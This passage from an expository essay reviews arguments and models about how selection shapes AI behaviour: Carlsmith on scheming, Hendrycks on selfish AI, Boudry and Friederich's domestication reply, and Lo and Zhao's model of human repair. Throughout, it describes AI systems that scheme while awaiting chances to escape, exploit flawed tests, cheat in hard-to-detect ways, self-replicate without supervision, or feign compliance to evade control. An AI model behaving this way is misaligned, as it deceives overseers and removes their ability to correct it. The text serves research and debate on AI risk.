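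But schemers must also work out why good behaviour serves their long-term goal and watch for chances to escape. If this extra thinking makes their performance slightly worse, long selection could make them rare. Suppose that schemers and saints start in equal numbers and that schemers leave 0.1 per cent fewer copies in each round. After 1,000 rounds there would be 37 schemers for every 100 saints, and after 10,000 rounds about one for every 22,000. Ordinary training adjusts one network and doesn't breed a population, so these figures only illustrate how a small disadvantage accumulates. Carlsmith acknowledges that the disadvantage may be too small to matter beside other influences. In 2023 he estimated the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model trained by standard methods and somewhat more capable than humans.

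Longer training also magnifies the effect of any error in the measure. If one test in a hundred rewards a trick, a model with the intended values falls slightly behind a reward-seeking model each time that test comes up, and the losses accumulate. Very long selection would therefore favour the intended values only if the measure had no exploitable errors and models with other values were at some disadvantage when imitating them.

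### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

Companies, armies and customers decide which trained AI systems to copy and which to drop. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development as a result. AI systems vary, developers retain features of successful ones in their successors, and some systems spread faster than others, which satisfies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the circumstances in which animals evolve cooperation are unlikely to hold between advanced AI systems and people. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

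Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and a rival that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has and some extra ones, so it sometimes earns more. The rival grows, and other companies copy its agent. A careful developer can't solve the problem by making its own systems safe, because less scrupulous developers would outcompete it. The process could be fast, since Hendrycks thinks that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime. He presents all this as hypothetical and suggests ways to prevent it, such as designing agents' motivations carefully and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

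### Domestic animals and wild ones

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). Lewontin's conditions don't specify what does the selecting, and dogs satisfy all three. Breeders have kept meek, obedient dogs and destroyed or refused to breed from aggressive ones, so selection has made most breeds less selfish towards people. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then relying on a narrower meaning, in which selection is blind, to predict selfishness.

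Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domestic, since most choose their own mates, but AI systems are still fully domestic. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not descend from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Developers also generally try to weed out systems that deceive or threaten users. They borrow ideas from competing lineages and redesign whole systems at once, whereas selection in the wild mostly works through small changes along a line of descent. Domestic AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them to be lethal, as people have bred dogs to fight.

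Hendrycks's main worry was competition between breeders. Boudry (2025) replies in *The Selfish Machine* that a ruthless market doesn't have to produce ruthless products. Flying has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, because passengers insist on safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Boudry adds that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers.

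The analogy with breeding is good, but breeders also get traits they didn't select for. A farmer who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in shared cages would also, without wanting to, breed hens that peck their cagemates. Failures can also be harder to detect in AI agents than in aeroplanes, because a customer may never learn that an agent cut a corner. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would have a motive to hide selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish. That is true of deliberate deception, but imperfect inspection can favour hidden misbehaviour even when nobody intends to hide it. Suppose 100 agents cheat openly and 100 cheat in ways that are hard to see. If inspectors remove 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, nine tenths of the remaining cheats are ones that are hard to see. Baker's experiment showed something similar within training,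 but Boudry and Friederich would require it to happen over many generations of AI systems before calling it Darwinian.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision, with the most aggressive surviving. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warns that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts the distinction but places ecosystem scenarios further off than Müller and colleagues do. Boudry and Friederich also point out that even feral AI systems might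 not undergo blind selection, because intelligent ones could plan their own successors.

### Lo and Zhao's model of human help

AI systems under partial human control might still depend on people for repairs. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to study when this dependence would make selection favour systems that help people. Their results follow from assumptions, and they haven't observed AI lineages evolving this way.

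A lineage in the model is a group of AI copies with the same inherited behaviour. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy takes either an aligned action, which helps people but reduces its own replication, or a self-directed one, which is devoted entirely to replication. Occasionally a failure affects the whole lineage at once, for example because its copies share faulty software. People then restore some of the copies, and may favour those that helped them.

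Suppose that such a failure happens in 2 per cent of cycles, that aligned action reduces a copy's output by a tenth, and that people restore every aligned copy and no others.

| Action | Copies left after a normal cycle | Copies left after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.8 | 1 |
| Self-directed | 2 | 0 |

A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. A wholly aligned lineage survives but pays the cost in every normal cycle. As in the model of Brennan, Lo and Zhao, a mixture does best over the long run:

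| Share of aligned action | Long-run log growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 0% | dies out |
| 5% | 0.614 |
| 20% | 0.627 |
| 100% | 0.576 |

After 100 cycles, the 20 per cent lineage would typically be about 170 times as large as the fully aligned one. Alignment works here as insurance, and selection favours only as much of it as the risk justifies. The mixture is at a peak of growth for the lineage, but people would benefit more from a higher aligned share. As expected from the gradient argument, a small increase in that share slows growth only slightly. Raising it from 20 to 25 per cent provides a quarter more service and leaves the lineage only about 5 per cent smaller after 100 cycles. But the loss keeps compounding, so selection would eventually undo the change.

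People may also make mistakes, and the AI systems may be able to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao write *p* for the chance of a shared failure and *c* for the cost of aligned action. The targeting accuracy *s* is the chance that people help an aligned copy, and they help a self-directed one with chance 1 − *s*. The difference between these two chances is *r* = 2*s* − 1. Finally, *h* is the lineage's own capacity to restore copies, divided by the capacity that people supply. If people help only after failures, selection favours this share of aligned action:

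p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

A negative result means that selection favours no alignment at all, and a result above 1 means full alignment. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is lost because people restore some copies that didn't earn it, and the third because the lineage can recover without them. With the same *p* and *c* as before, the formula gives:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration (h = 0) | Some self-restoration (h = 0.1) |
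|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Lo and Zhao express the condition for any alignment to survive as a threshold for either quantity. Targeting accuracy must satisfy

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

or, equivalently, the capacity for self-restoration must satisfy

h < rp / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, selection favours alignment only if people are more than 85.5 per cent accurate, even when the AI systems can't restore themselves. If people are perfectly accurate, alignment still disappears once the systems' own capacity reaches about a fifth of what people supply. When people help at random, so that *s* is one half, selection never favours alignment. A thriving human population may be good for all AI systems, but a lineage that helps people is at a disadvantage to rivals that share the benefit without helping.

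Rewards in normal cycles can favour alignment much more strongly than repairs can. If people add a bonus worth a fraction *B* of a copy's normal output, full alignment becomes the fastest-growing behaviour when *rB* is at least *c*. With a cost of a tenth, the bonus needed is just over 11 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy and 50 per cent at 60 per cent accuracy.

The predicted share depends heavily on the assumption that copies in a lineage act independently. If they all took the same action in each cycle, the lineage couldn't spread its risk, and one of the two pure strategies would usually grow fastest. The predicted share also depends on the length of a cycle, because *p* and *c* are amounts per cycle.

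### How selection can remove the conditions for alignment

Even if people target their help accurately now, AI lineages may come to need it less. Suppose a lineage can spend part of its output on backup systems. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours either serving people or building backups, whichever gives more protection per unit of output, and that the switch is abrupt. With 95 per cent accuracy and the parameters above, alignment drops from 15 per cent to zero as soon as investing 1 per cent of output in backups saves more than about 0.09 copies for each copy exposed to a failure.

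Growth can have the same effect without better technology. If people can restore only a fixed total number of copies, each copy's expected share shrinks as the AI population grows. If a lineage's own capacity starts at 3 per cent of the human contribution per copy, tenfold growth raises that ratio to 30 per cent, above the limit of about a fifth. In the model, the loss of alignment becomes permanent if AI systems can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures keep shrinking the population, and alignment may return.

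The people who do the targeting also face a prisoner's dilemma. Checking how an AI system has behaved takes effort, while everyone may benefit from better-behaved systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, careful and careless helping are heritable human behaviours, and careful helpers die out if everyone benefits equally. They can spread if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once they are common enough to induce some alignment. This part of the model seems the least realistic over short periods, since governments and companies can pay for inspections without waiting for human populations to evolve.

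Some alignment may also be too little to benefit people. If aligned and self-directed actions affect people equally strongly in opposite directions, more than half of actions must be aligned for AI to benefit people on balance. In the first example, repairs alone never support an aligned share above a fifth. The human population in the model could therefore shrink while selection still favoured some help for it.

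People could instead restrict any AI system they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao find that this favours real compliance only within a range of penalties. If penalties are too weak, self-direction is still advantageous. If they are very strong and inspection is imperfect, selection favours systems that look compliant or evade control. Alignment established by restrictions also erodes after people lift them, unless another human response still gives aligned systems an advantage.
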